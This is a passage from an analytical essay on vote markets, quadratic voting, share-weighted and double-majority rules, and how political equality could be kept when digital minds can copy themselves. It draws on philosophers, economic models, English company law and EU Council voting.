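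James Stacey Taylor does not support vote markets, but he has tried to design one that the rich could not dominate. The price of a vote would depend on the seller's wealth, and buyers would have to purchase packages of votes that matched the make-up of society. At least two buyers with equal budgets would have to compete.

| Class | People | Typical wealth | Price of a vote | Votes per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
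| Poor | 30 | $10,000 | $1 | 3 |
| Middle | 60 | $500,000 | $50 | 6 |
| Rich | 10 | $100 million | $10,000 | 1 |

A package costs $10,303, more than a poor person owns. Archer and colleagues calculate that one rich person could buy all 100 votes for $103,030, about a thousandth of their wealth, while eleven poor people together would have to spend nearly everything they had. Giving the buyers equal budgets does not solve this, since the competing parties might all represent rich donors. The rule is also not split-proof, because a party could get two budgets by splitting into two parties with almost the same programme.

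Archer and colleagues accept that strict limits on donations and budgets could keep the rich from dominating. But they argue that the market would then be too small to deliver the promised benefits, and that fixed prices would be a poor measure of how strongly people felt. Their argument is persuasive against Taylor's scheme, but it does not rule out all other designs. For example, people could express strong preferences by spending equal budgets of credits that they could not exchange for money. That would not be a market in Freiman's sense, because nobody could sell votes for money.

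### Why votes sell cheaply

A vote sale affects people who take no part in it. Suppose a buyer in the community of 100 wants a law that takes 100 a month from each of the other 99 people and gives the buyer the resulting 9,900. Someone who thinks their vote has one chance in a thousand of deciding the matter expects selling it to cost them only 0.10 a month, and may gladly accept 10 for it. The buyer can buy 50 votes for 500 and, with their own vote, pass the law. Each seller then loses 100 a month, as does each of the 49 people who refused to sell.

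The sellers could demand far more if they acted together, but they would have to stop each other from selling separately. Archer and colleagues report Taylor's point that coordinating is harder for a large number of poor people than for a few rich buyers.

*Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) models two parties competing to buy votes. The parties take turns announcing a price at which they will buy up to a bare majority, and may raise their offers but not withdraw them. Voters then sell to the higher bidder. The party that values victory more wins at almost no cost. If budgets limit spending, the party with the larger budget wins. The weaker party stays out because it would have to pay for any votes it bought even if it lost.

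In their example, two of three voters prefer party X, by values of 3.1 and 2.1, and the third prefers party Y by 5.1. Victory is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to Y, and the parties must make offers in whole units. Y offers 1 per vote, buys two votes and wins. If X made a rival bid, Y could raise its price to 2 per vote. X would not match that, because two votes would cost 4.

If the parties can only make promises that they must keep once elected, X wins. Y starts at a disadvantage because it must first overcome the second voter's preference for X. Promises also cost a losing party nothing, so Y keeps bidding up to its limit, and X may have to promise the second voter 2 to win. This weakens Freiman's comparison between vote buying and campaign promises. Voters receive very little when parties pay them directly, and their preferences don't affect the result, but competition through promises makes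 the preferences of voters near the middle matter and may give those voters much more.

Dekel and colleagues cite historical work by Anderson and Tollison that fits this pattern. Before Britain and the United States introduced the secret ballot, buyers apparently paid small sums for votes, and the end of vote buying contributed to higher social spending.

The prediction of tiny payments assumes that each party knows fairly accurately what victory is worth to the other. With more uncertainty, both might spend substantial amounts. The model also does not show that vote buying always lowers total welfare, which can rise if the amount each party will pay reflects how much its supporters stand to gain. But a voter who is unlikely to decide the result will sell to either side, so the price contains no information about what that voter wants. If every decision had to be unanimous, each vote would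 be decisive and its owner could demand full compensation, but a single holdout could block any decision.

### A market among the voters themselves

Freiman's argument about strong preferences concerns voters who buy votes from each other. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) studies this case, starting with three people with one vote each. Maud and Mary prefer one option, with strengths of 10 and 12, while Eve prefers the other with a strength of 30. The first option wins under majority rule, although Eve has more at stake than the other two combined.

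Eve needs to buy only one vote, but no single market price makes the number of votes for sale equal the number she wants. If she buys Maud's vote, Mary's becomes worthless, and Mary will sell it for anything. So at any positive price that Maud accepts, more votes are for sale than Eve wants. At a price of zero, Eve still wants a vote, but nobody has a reason to give her one.

Casella and colleagues solve this by requiring supply and demand to match only on average. They also assume that nobody knows which option the others prefer, and that each option is equally likely to be anyone's favourite. In the equilibrium they describe, everyone except the two people with the strongest preferences offers to sell. The person with the strongest preference tries to buy a majority. The one with the second strongest sometimes does the same and sometimes sells. With n voters, the price is usually

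price = second-highest value / (n + 1)

For Maud, Mary and Eve this is 12/4, or 3. The market moves votes towards people who care more, but whenever trade takes place, one of them ends up with a majority of the votes and decides alone.

The next table shows the average chance that a voter gets the result they want, first without trade and then after one person buys a majority. The buyer always wins, and every other voter has an even chance of agreeing with the buyer.

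| Voters | Majority rule without trade | After one voter buys a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| 9 | 63.7% | 55.6% |
| 501 | 51.8% | 50.1% |

The market can still produce more total benefit than majority rule if the buyer cares enough, which with 501 voters means roughly 20 times as much as the average voter. Casella and colleagues prove that majority rule always does better in a large enough electorate, provided there is a limit to how strongly anyone can care. The proof assumes that people with strong preferences are equally likely to be on either side. A purchase might help in Freiman's example, where an intense minority is on one side, but Casella and colleagues report that related work also favours majority rule when the two sides differ in size.

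They tested the theory with students at the California Institute of Technology in groups of five or nine. They gave each student one vote, a preferred option and points to be won if that option prevailed. The students had two minutes to trade before each vote. One of the two students with the most at stake obtained a majority of the votes in the following share of the 20 rounds.

| Group size | All rounds | Last five rounds of each session |
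|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5% | 80% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |

High prices may explain why larger groups seldom had a dictator. In one version with nine students, the theory predicted a price of about 50 points if students were indifferent to risk. The estimated long-run price was 143 points. At that price, the four extra votes needed for a majority would cost 572 points. The student with the most at stake could win 753 points, and already had at least an even chance of winning them without buying any votes. Prices fell with experience, so votes might become more concentrated in a market that ran for years than they did in these short sessions.

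Casella and colleagues compared earnings with what majority rule would have produced in eight versions of the experiment. Trading was significantly better in one version, significantly worse in four and about equal in three. It did worst when several students had a lot at stake. Freiman wrote that there was too little evidence to suggest vote markets would worsen results. These experiments provide some evidence that they would, although small groups voting on points differ greatly from a national election.

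### Quadratic voting

*Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) proposes *quadratic voting*, a different way to let people pay for influence. People buy votes from the state, and v votes cost v². The state then returns the money to everyone in equal parts.

A fixed price per vote would favour the person who cared most. Suppose each vote costs 1 and raises the chance that the buyer's side wins by one percentage point. Someone who would gain 1,000 from a project values each vote at 10 and buys many. Someone who would lose 50 values each vote at 0.50 and buys none. If 21 people would each lose 50, their total loss of 1,050 would exceed the supporter's gain, but none of them would buy a vote against the project.

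With quadratic prices, each further vote costs more than the last. A person who values the result at b, and thinks each vote changes the chance of success by p, gains pb from one more vote. The extra cost of a vote is about 2v, so the person stops buying when 2v = pb:

v = pb/2

If everyone has the same estimate of p, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Posner and Weyl illustrate this with three groups of ten people, where p is one in a hundred.

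| Each person in the group | Effect of the project | Votes bought | Cost | Money returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Gains 1,600 | 8 for | 64 | 28 |
| Second group | Loses 800 | 4 against | 16 | 28 |
| Third group | Loses 400 | 2 against | 4 | 28 |

The project passes by 80 votes to 60 and yields a net gain of 4,000. Under majority rule it would have lost 20 to 10. The method works best in large electorates, where people are more likely to agree on the chance that one vote matters. Wealth still affects the result, because a rich person gives up less by spending the same amount, but Posner and Weyl argue that outcomes would be fairer than they are now.

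Quadratic prices reward splitting, as square-root weights do. A party that divides v votes equally among k minds pays v²/k instead of v², so ten copies that buy one vote each pay 10 in total, while a single buyer would pay 100 for ten votes. In the example of the 30 people, suppose two members of the second group each make 15 copies. Each lineage still spends 16, but its 16 minds buy one vote each, which gives it 16 votes instead of four. The opponents then have 84 votes and defeat the project without spending more.

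The copies also collect refunds. The state still returns 840, but now divides it among 60 minds, so each receives 14 instead of 28. Each of the two lineages spends 16 and gets 224 back.

The state could charge each lineage for its combined votes, but this would require a register of descent, and unrelated people could still exploit the same discount. A person who wants ten votes can buy five for 25 and pay a friend 25 to buy the other five, spending 50 instead of 100. To give nobody a reason to split their purchases, the price would have to be proportional to the number of votes, for the same reason that only proportional weights withstand splitting. But a proportional price brings back the advantage of the person who cares most. Designers therefore have to choose between preventing splitting and having votes reflect how strongly people feel without letting the keenest buyer dominate.

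Plurality's *⿻ Voting*, a book chapter Weyl helped write, acknowledges that quadratic rules are ideal only if voters act independently. The votes of independent people partly cancel out, so 10,000 of them carry about as much weight as 100 votes cast as a bloc. Copies are likely to act as a bloc. The chapter suggests discounting votes from people with close social ties, which would require an identity system that records those ties. Colorado's legislature has often used quadratic voting to set spending priorities, but its members are all known and cannot copy themselves.

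### Restrictions on transfer

A society could let people trade some parts of a share while protecting the vote. The main options differ in what a buyer could still do and what officials would need to know about people's identities.

| Restriction | What holders may sell | How a buyer could still gain control | Need for verified identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole share is inalienable | Income, once they receive it | Pay holders to vote as instructed | Confirm that the voter is the registered holder |
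| The asset is for sale but the vote stays with the holder | Income and asset | Pay holders who no longer have a stake | Confirm that the voter is the registered holder |
| Votes may only be leased, with an end date | The vote for a limited time | Pass lasting measures before the lease ends | None beyond secure accounts |
| No party may accumulate more than a set number of votes | Anything, up to the cap | Use other accounts, copies or friends | Find out who controls each account |

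An *inalienable* share is one that its holder cannot sell or give up. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 created a close example. It set up corporations to hold land and money for Alaska Natives, and those alive on 18 December 1971 could enrol as shareholders. They could not sell their shares for 20 years, and in 1987 Congress extended the ban until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Shares can pass to heirs, but heirs who are neither Alaska Natives nor their descendants receive dividends but cannot vote. A drawback of the ban is that holders cannot sell their shares to start a business or pay for an emergency.

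Letting people sell the asset but not the vote reduces that drawback. But someone who has sold the asset no longer gains when it does well, so they have less reason to vote carefully and may accept a smaller bribe. Companies have a similar problem, called empty voting, when a hedge fund votes shares without a financial stake in how the company does, though here the voter is a poor person.

For human voters, a ban on selling votes works largely because the ballot is secret, and a buyer who cannot see how someone voted has little reason to pay. A digital mind might be unable to keep its vote secret, because a buyer could inspect it directly or run a copy to see how it would vote. A stolen copy might also know every password its original knew, so the register would need to tie each vote to a particular machine or to a trusted custodian, who could be bribed or robbed.

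Leases are easier to enforce because software can return each vote automatically on a set date. But a party that leases a majority for one month could use that time to extend all leases indefinitely or transfer the common fund to itself. The constitution could bar leased votes from such decisions. Officials would then only need to mark which votes were on lease. They could apply the same rule to shares pledged as collateral, so that a lender who seized a share would receive its income while the borrower kept the vote.

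Caps are the hardest restriction to enforce. If nobody may hold more than five of the 100 votes, a buyer needs only 11 accounts to control a majority. Freiman's proposed limits on vote buying have the same weakness. Proof that each account belongs to a different person would not be enough, because people can sell their verified accounts, as some did on Idena. A cap works better if votes are also inalienable, because a buyer must then keep paying many separate people, any of whom could take the money and report the offer.

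## What equality among persons loses when votes follow shares

A ban on vote sales keeps votes with the people who received them, but it does not make them equals. Supporters of share-weighted rules can reply that these rules also treat people equally because they apply one formula to everyone. Whether that is enough depends on what the formula counts equally: persons, lineages or units of a resource.

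### Persons, lineages and units

Suppose the digital mind in the community of 100 has made its 150 copies. The 151 digital minds share 505 units of compute equally, and each of the 99 humans holds 5 units, for a total of 1,000.

| Comparison | One vote per mind | One vote per lineage | One vote per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human's voting weight against that of one mind in the digital lineage | Equal | 151 times | About 1.5 times |
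| A human's voting weight against that of the whole digital lineage | 1/151 | Equal | 1/101 |
| A human's votes per unit held against the lineage's | 0.67 times | 101 times | Equal |

Each rule creates one kind of equality and violates the other two. If everyone had held 10 units before the copying, all three rules would have given each person 1 per cent of the vote.

Equality between units is the easiest to give up, because a unit of compute has no interests. Such equality matters only through its effects on persons, such as removing the gain from splitting. Equality between lineages is harder to judge. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, the philosopher Kolodny (2025) maintains that only individuals have claims, so any objection to a social structure must be some individual's own. If copies are separate individuals, a copy's complaint is not answered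 by the fact that its lineage has as many votes as any other.

### Equality that everyone can see

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, derives equal votes from the principle that a society should advance everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what that requires, so each person must be able to see that the society treats them as an equal, even when it adopts policies they think unjust. This *public equality*, as Christiano calls it, requires an equal say in collective decisions, liberal rights such as freedom of expression, and an economic minimum. Since all three are necessary, a state could not make up for a copy's tiny vote by giving it a generous income.

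Christiano (2015) argues in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* that three interests support giving each person an equal say. People's judgements lean towards their own interests, so each person needs a say to correct for the bias of others. People also have interests in feeling at home in their society and in being recognised as equals. A new copy shares its original's judgements, so at first either could correct for bias on behalf of both, but not once they have different jobs or landlords. The interest in recognition does not depend on whether they disagree. Mladenović (2015) explains in *Public Equality, Democracy and Justice* that Christiano bases equal status on a person's capacity to recognise and create value. A copy would have that capacity as fully as its original.

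Christiano thinks that if a legislature barred one blameless citizen from voting in an election or two, even this small violation could justify overturning the law. A copy with 1/151 of a vote loses far more, because over time it has as much weight as someone who may vote in only one of every 151 elections, or once every 604 years if elections are four years apart.

Pointing out that the formula is public and the same for all is a weak defence, because Prussia's three-class franchise also applied one formula to every taxpayer. A defender could draw a better argument from Christiano's own theory, which holds that equal votes are especially fitting in a *common world*, where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with everyone else's, so that people have roughly equal stakes in how society develops. A copy that runs for an afternoon and then merges with its original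 arguably does not belong to that world, unlike a copy that lives and works under the same laws as its neighbours.

### Inferiority without a master

Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that democracy matters because nobody should stand above or below anyone else. One person can stand above another, even without being able to give them orders, by having greater power over the other members of a group to which both belong, unless something else in their relationship tempers the difference. A human with a full vote stands above a copy with 1/151 of a vote in this way. If votes followed compute, a human with more hardware would also stand above a human with less.

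People can also rank below others even with equal power. Kolodny imagines a law that punishes and condemns assaults on white people more severely than assaults on black people, although both punishments deter equally well. By the same reasoning, a voter register that lists some citizens as hundredths of a voter might wrong them even if their votes would never have changed a result.

Republican philosophers usually identify the wrong as *domination*, which means exposure to someone else's power to interfere with one's choices. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) discusses the proposal that they should oppose subordination instead. A copy that owns its hardware and has strong legal rights may avoid domination but still be subordinate, ranking below its neighbours. A copy that rents hardware from a party with most of the compute votes suffers both wrongs, because that party can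 switch it off and can also write the law on switching minds off.

Philosophers disagree about whether unequal political power is enough by itself to make people unequal in status. Alexander Motchoulski denies that it is, and Zuehl (2023) replies to him in *Equality, Democracy, and the Nature of Status*. If Motchoulski is right, a community that regarded fractional votes as bookkeeping and otherwise treated copies as equals might avoid giving them a lower rank. Belgium's experience is discouraging, because workers there resented having fewer votes than others so much that they went on strike.

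Equal votes do not guarantee equal standing either. An original that can count on 150 loyal copies to vote with it has far more power over the community than any human, so a headcount rule preserves equality only among voters who make up their own minds.

### Fair terms of participation

In *Political Equality* (1989), Charles Beitz argues that fair terms of participation are those that nobody has good reason to refuse, given people's interests in recognition, equitable treatment and informed public debate. On this view, fairness doesn't always require equal power over results, so some unequal weights can be fair. Humans have good reason to refuse a rule that lets one neighbour take control by copying itself, but a copy also has good reason to refuse a permanent 1/151 of a vote, especially if the community could have protected humans in another way, such as a quota on copying.

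This copy can have a complaint even if it would never have existed under a quota. People can object to an injustice without which they would not exist, as a child whose parents met as slaves can object to slavery.

Besides equal formal rights, John Rawls wanted political liberties to have a *fair value*, meaning that people with similar ability and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy, whatever their economic class. Votes by compute violate this because they turn wealth into votes. Lineage shares do better, since rich and poor lineages have one vote each, but a mind that shares its lineage's vote with many copies may have much less chance of influencing policy than an equally able mind that has few copies.

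Equal votes also fall short of Rawls's standard, because people with money, social position or a reputation for expertise have influence far beyond the ballot, as Guerrero points out in *Power Inversion Democracy*. Guerrero suggests giving these people weaker votes. In one version, officials rank everyone by power and divide them into 100 equal groups. Each vote has a weight of 1 in the most powerful group and 100 in the least powerful. This is nearly the reverse of votes by compute, and it would fail if minds could copy themselves. In a large country, a powerful mind that divided its money and contacts among 1,000 copies might raise its total weight from 1 to 100,000.

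### The vote as protection

Votes also protect people from neglect, as Mill argued, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* cites some evidence for this. African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965.

This protection is weakest when many minds share one vote. Promising 10 a month to each mind in the digital lineage would cost a politician 1,510 a month and could win one vote, while the same promise to the 99 humans would cost 990 and could win 99. A politician looking for cheap votes will court the humans first, and each new copy makes the lineage more expensive to please. Copies would still benefit if many other lineages wanted the same laws, but a single large lineage with unusual needs would have few allies.

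Bostrom and Shulman warn that if employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself to form an enormous exploited underclass. A lineage rule would give that whole underclass a single vote. Bostrom and Shulman also conclude that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, even those as capable as a human adult.

A headcount rule would protect the copies but not the humans, who would have only 1 per cent of the votes once the lineage had 9,801 members. Constitutional rights can help whichever side has few votes, for instance by forbidding the deletion of minds or the seizure of homes. But these rights work only if courts enforce them and the majority does not repeal them, so they cannot fully replace votes.

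### Power in proportion to stakes

In the best philosophical case for unequal votes, *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, not their wealth. Equal votes let a majority with little at stake impose a great loss on a minority. The same principle explains why a town should decide local matters and why individuals should decide for themselves what to believe.

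Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem about voting. For a choice between options x and y, they give person i the following weight:

weight = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

Here Iᵢ(x) measures how well person i's interests fare under x, and the function f can give extra importance to people who are badly off. If everyone votes in their own interest, the option with the higher total of f across all persons wins. A vote is still necessary because officials may know how much a choice matters to people without knowing which option they prefer.

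Holdings are a poor measure of these stakes. Suppose interests depend only on income and f is the square root. A rich person whose income would fall from 10,000 to 8,100 has a stake of 100 − 90, or 10. A poor person whose income would fall from 400 to 100 has the same stake, 20 − 10, although the rich person would lose more than six times as much money. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes by human flourishing rather than in narrow financial terms, so an example that counts only income simplifies their view.

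What someone has at stake also changes from one decision to the next, but their holding carries the same weight in every vote. Suppose the community votes on whether to cut the data centre's power every winter. The cut would benefit each human by 1 and harm each of the 151 digital minds by 5.

| Basis of the vote | For the cut | Against the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | 99 | 755 |
| Minds | 99 | 151 |
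| Lineages | 99 | 1 |
| Compute, with 505 units in the digital lineage's hands | 495 | 505 |
| Compute, with all 1,000 units in human hands | 1,000 | 0 |

Digital minds that rent their hardware have as much to lose as those that own it, but only the owners get votes when votes are allocated by compute.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also want votes to depend on how much a decision affects each person, and they deny that a large sum of money at stake always means a strong interest. A few poor people who might lose a site important to their traditional way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment there. Unlike Brighouse and Fleurbaey, Angell and Huseby oppose building a theory of justice into the weights. They think citizens, who dispute what justice requires, should settle that dispute by voting.

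Both versions of the argument from stakes support giving a lineage more votes as it copies itself, because each copy has interests of its own and adds to the lineage's total stake. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. A maker might also gain votes by designing minds with superhumanly strong preferences, a possibility that Shulman and Bostrom discuss. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves accept one equal vote per citizen in general elections, because they think citizens' stakes are roughly equal.

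### One voice and an equal choice

A better argument for lineage shares is that the votes of exact copies may not be independent. If 151 minds reach the same judgement by the same reasoning, their 151 votes express one opinion. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, provided that the voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right.

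Suppose everyone in the community has a 60 per cent chance of being right about some question, and the copies always agree with one another. If the lineage has one vote and a coin toss settles ties, the community decides correctly about 98 per cent of the time. If the lineage has 151 votes, it decides every question alone, and the community is right only 60 per cent of the time.

This argument is strong when a question has a right answer that everyone is looking for, but much weaker when interests conflict. If the community is deciding whether to delete the copies, 151 lives are at stake even if the copies agree about everything.

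Supporters of lineage shares can also appeal to fairness among people who may copy themselves. Everyone starts with one vote and may divide it, but nobody can enlarge it at someone else's expense. Goodin and Tanasoca, whose proposal Angell and Huseby examine, defend a similar equality for people with interests in several countries. Each person would have one vote in total and could divide it among those countries.

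Goodin and Tanasoca would give each person one vote in total. Angell and Huseby object that this equalises votes for their own sake, without regard to how votes affect people's lives. The objection is more serious for lineage shares, because a copier divides one vote among minds that may each have a life to lead.

The original's free choice also does not settle whether the distribution of power is justified for its copies, even if they remember making that choice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that joining an association voluntarily justifies any distribution of power within it, especially when leaving is hard, and a copy cannot leave its lineage at all.

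### Substrate, origin and the human-copying test

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the principle that a mind's origin does not affect its moral status. They paired it with a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that minds with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status whatever they are made of.

A law that reserves votes for biological humans violates the substrate principle if its reason is that digital minds matter less. Votes by compute are consistent with both principles, since a unit counts the same whoever holds it. But a person who has no compute gets no vote, so a rule can satisfy both principles and still be unjust. Lineage shares depend on where a mind came from, though not on what it is made of. A mind that engineers built from scratch could have a whole vote while an identical mind made by copying has a hundredth of one,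 and only their histories would explain the difference.

That is not necessarily discrimination, because the principles concern status, not every kind of treatment. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a life-saving treatment might go to a younger patient, who would benefit more, without implying that an older one has a lower status. They think the principles matter most for preventing digital minds from becoming an abused subordinate caste. Their reason for limiting the power of illegal copies is to discourage mass production, which could also justify limits on lawful copies made to win elections. But it does not explain why a copy made for another purpose should have a hundredth of a vote for life.

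Identical twins come from one embryo, but nobody proposes to give them half a vote each, so a common origin is not reason enough to divide a vote. This weakens the support that lineage shares seem at first to get from Shulman and Bostrom's test, which is whether we would accept the same rule for humans who could duplicate themselves. Nobody can produce twins in bulk to win an election, and twins grow up to vote as they like.

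The test's result also depends on who has to accept the rule. Suppose people choose a rule for the community without knowing who they will be. If they are equally likely to be any of the 100 original persons, a lineage share looks safe, because only one of the 100 makes copies. If they are equally likely to be any of the 250 minds, they have a 60 per cent chance of getting 1/151 of a vote, and most would probably refuse the rule. To choose between these versions of the test, we must already know whether copies are separate persons.

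### When copies become separate persons

Bostrom and Shulman compare copies with the stages of a single life. We hold people responsible for what they did decades earlier, and two recent copies may be more alike than a person of seventy and the same person at twenty. Copies might therefore share some rights and responsibilities, such as those attached to a reputation or intellectual property. But the stages of a life never need separate votes in the same election because they follow one another, whereas copies exist at the same time, and one can be in pain while another is not.

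A copy of a mind may gain different claims at different times. A claim not to suffer begins as soon as the second mind has experiences, even if they match the first mind's exactly. A claim to separate legal protection begins when the copies' interests can conflict. That may be immediately, because each may want to be the one that continues if the hardware can run only one of them. The case for a separate vote becomes stronger as the copies form their own judgements about public affairs.

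Brighouse and Fleurbaey's discussion of children suggests a way to handle gradual change. They accept age as a test of readiness to vote because it is a tolerable guide to competence and does not stigmatise anyone. Time since copying would also avoid stigma if every copy eventually received a full vote, whereas a permanent fraction of a vote would stigmatise a copy for life. They also oppose giving parents extra votes in general elections on their children's behalf, and would have the whole electorate represent children's interests instead. By the same reasoning, an original should not cast its copies' votes while they wait.

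Unlike children, copies do not all develop at a similar pace. Some may disagree within a week and others never. If the law gave every copy a full vote after a fixed time, a patient party could still gain votes by making loyal copies, but if copies never received full votes, some people would still be sharing one vote long after they had nothing in common except an ancestor.

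## Mixed rules that combine headcount with shares

A headcount rule lets whoever makes the most copies take control, while a share-weighted rule can leave a person with no vote. A constitution could combine the two by adding the votes from each, or by requiring every proposal to pass under both. It could also keep one vote per person and restrict which new minds receive one.

### Part by head and part by share

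Suppose a fraction k of all votes goes equally to every mind, and the rest follows shares of some resource, such as compute. A party with a fraction s of the resource has

votes = k × (its minds / all minds) + (1 − k) × s

If only this party makes copies, its minds eventually make up nearly the whole population, and its share of the vote approaches k + (1 − k)s. If the party holds a fifth of the resource, that limit is 0.2 + 0.8k, which exceeds one half only if k is above 0.375. When k is just above 0.375, the party needs many copies to reach a majority. At k = 0.4, a digital mind with a fifth of the resource in the community of 100 would need 1,881 copies.

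| Party's share of the resource | Highest k at which copying cannot bring a majority |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.495 |
| 10% | 0.444 |
| 20% | 0.375 |
| 30% | 0.286 |
| 40% | 0.167 |

Parties can also act together, so k has to be low enough for the largest likely coalition, not just the largest single holder. The IMF's basic votes create a blend of this kind, with k at only about 0.055.

A low k disadvantages minds that own little. Suppose 90 of the 100 members own nothing, the digital mind owns a fifth of the resource, and nine other people own the rest. The table shows their votes when k is 0.375.

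| | Before copying | After 150 copies | As copies increase without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 people who own nothing | 34% | 14% | 0% |
| Nine other owners | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| Digital mind and its copies | 13% | 35% | 50% |

Nine tenths of the people start with a third of the votes, all from the headcount part of the rule. They therefore bear about nine tenths of the resulting loss of voting power when the digital mind copies itself.

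No value of k solves this. People who own nothing can win a vote on their own only if k is above one half. But then any party that makes enough copies can also win, even if it has no resources of its own and must borrow the hardware. If every party runs as many minds as its compute allows, the headcount part also follows compute, and k no longer matters. Counting lineages instead of minds in the headcount part would remove the gain from copying, but would require a register of descent.

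### Two majorities at once

Under a *double majority*, a proposal passes only if it has the support of a majority of persons and the holders of a majority of shares. In the same community, the digital mind can block any proposal once it has made 98 copies, because it and its copies are then 99 of the 198 persons. To pass one, it still needs the support of other owners who together hold more than 30 per cent of the resource.

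If a new law would bring each of the 99 humans 50 a month, the lineage could use its veto to demand almost 4,950 a month for its consent. Copying also makes it easier for the lineage to pass its own proposals. Before copying, it had to persuade 50 other people as well as the owners. With 99 copies, it has a majority of persons by itself and needs only the owners' consent.

A party that already holds most of the shares can gain control by making enough copies to form a majority of persons too. That second majority was the only check on it, and it can probably make more copies than anyone else.

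English law requires a double majority, of persons and of holdings, to approve a *scheme of arrangement*, which companies use for takeovers and to restructure debt. According to Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer's *Schemes of Arrangement* (2017), a scheme needs the approval of a majority in number of the shareholders or creditors who vote, and that majority must hold 75 per cent of the value voted. The headcount requirement stops a few large creditors from imposing terms on many small ones.

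In 2017 an opponent of Severn Trent's takeover of Dee Valley, a water company, split a holding among more than 430 people, giving each one share. The National Law Review reports that 466 of the 828 members who voted opposed the takeover, although holders of more than 75 per cent of the voted shares supported it. The chairman rejected the new holders' votes, and the High Court upheld his decision, finding that people who accepted a single share as part of such a plan could not have considered the interests of shareholders as a class. A court would find it harder to reach the same conclusion about copies that had to live under the law they were voting on.

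Splitting shareholdings can also help a proposal pass. Erskine Chambers cites a 2009 Hong Kong case, *Re PCCW*, in which the Court of Appeal rejected an attempt to reach the majority in number by manipulating shareholdings.

Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer suggest that companies protect themselves by setting a high minimum for transfers of debt, so that nobody can divide a loan into hundreds of small claims. A minimum holding per voter would limit how many copies could vote, but it would also exclude the poor minds that the headcount is meant to protect. In 2001, a British government report recommended abolishing the headcount test, partly because judges can consider small creditors when they decide whether a scheme is fair. Parliament had not abolished it by the time of the Dee Valley case.

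### The EU Council's double majority

The Council of the European Union, where national governments vote on EU laws, combines a count of states with a count of people. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, about 80 per cent of EU legislation passes this way. A proposal needs the support of at least 55 per cent of the member states, now 15 of 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If fewer than four states vote against, the proposal passes regardless of their population.

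Requiring a minimum number of states would limit what a government could gain by copying digital minds. Germany has 83.5 million of the EU's 452.2 million people. If official statistics included digital minds, Germany would need about 115 million digital residents to reach 35 per cent of the population, and it would still need three other states to block a proposal. With about 601 million, it could meet the population requirement for passing a proposal alone, but it would still need the support of 14 other states.

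Those residents would soon count, because the Council of the European Union updates its population figures each January from the previous year's data, as it did for 2026 in *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025). Regular updates avoid the long disputes that IMF members have over quotas, but they also reward population growth within about a year.

A trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur shows how requiring two majorities can lead to concessions. In December 2025 the European Commission had to postpone the signing because too few governments supported it. The Brussels Times' *EU governments approve controversial Mersocur trade deal after 25 years of talks* reports that the Commission's president then proposed changes to farm spending and rules to win over Italy. Governments also agreed to investigate when certain farm imports rise by 5 per cent, instead of the 10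 per cent the Commission had proposed.

*Mercosur, the next steps after the painful green light from the Twenty-Seven* (Romano, 2026) reports that the agreement passed in January with the support of 21 states and 68.8 per cent of the population. If Italy had voted no, 20 states would still have been in favour, but with less than 56 per cent of the population. Italy could therefore demand a lot in return for its vote. That may be reasonable for a government that represents 59 million people, but it is much less so for a party that has made copies to gain the same bargaining power.

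Belgium abstained because its federal and regional governments could not agree on a position, as CAP Reform's *The looming Mercosur tragedy* (2025) had predicted. An abstention makes either threshold harder to reach because the Council measures both against all members, not just those that vote. If a community of digital minds also measured its thresholds against everyone on its register, a party could block proposals with copies that never voted.

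Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, measure the Council's capacity to act as the share of all possible combinations of states that could pass a proposal, which is only 13.2 per cent. If every government decided its vote by tossing a coin, about one proposal in eight would pass, compared with one in two under a simple majority of the 27 states. In practice, many more proposals pass because governments often agree.

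Different thresholds could raise the figure to 20.8 per cent without changing any country's power on the Shapley–Shubik index by more than 3.5 per cent of its present level. But Petróczy and Csató find that any rule that raises the figure is worse for either a majority of the states or states with a majority of the population, which gives that group a reason to oppose the change.

### Restrictions on AI voters

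Goldstein and Salib regard a flood of AI votes as a form of the tyranny of the majority, for which constitutions already have two remedies. One is to weight votes in favour of minorities, as the US Senate does by giving every state two seats. The other is to put some decisions beyond ordinary legislation, as the Bill of Rights does. They list several ways to adapt these remedies to AI but don't choose among them. Each requires officials to verify something different.

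To identify and exclude AIs that only serve a particular person, officials could change that person's instructions and see whether the AI's vote changed. But a developer could pass this test by building AIs that sincerely held the customer's opinions and took no instructions.

A cap on the combined vote of all AIs is easier to enforce, because officials only have to tell AIs from humans, though even that may be difficult with uploads. The cap protects humans, but it doesn't protect AIs from one another. Suppose AIs may have at most 30 per cent of the votes, and the community has ten independent digital minds besides the lineage of 151. The lineage gets 28 per cent and the other ten share less than 2 per cent. The lineage then needs support from about a third of the humans to win a majority.

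Limits on reproduction deal with both payments and votes, but enforcing them requires officials to find every new mind, including those on private machines and abroad. Punishment may also be ineffective. Bostrom and Shulman point out that minds designed to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal would not fear personal penalties, so the law might have to target the goal or the minds' creators.

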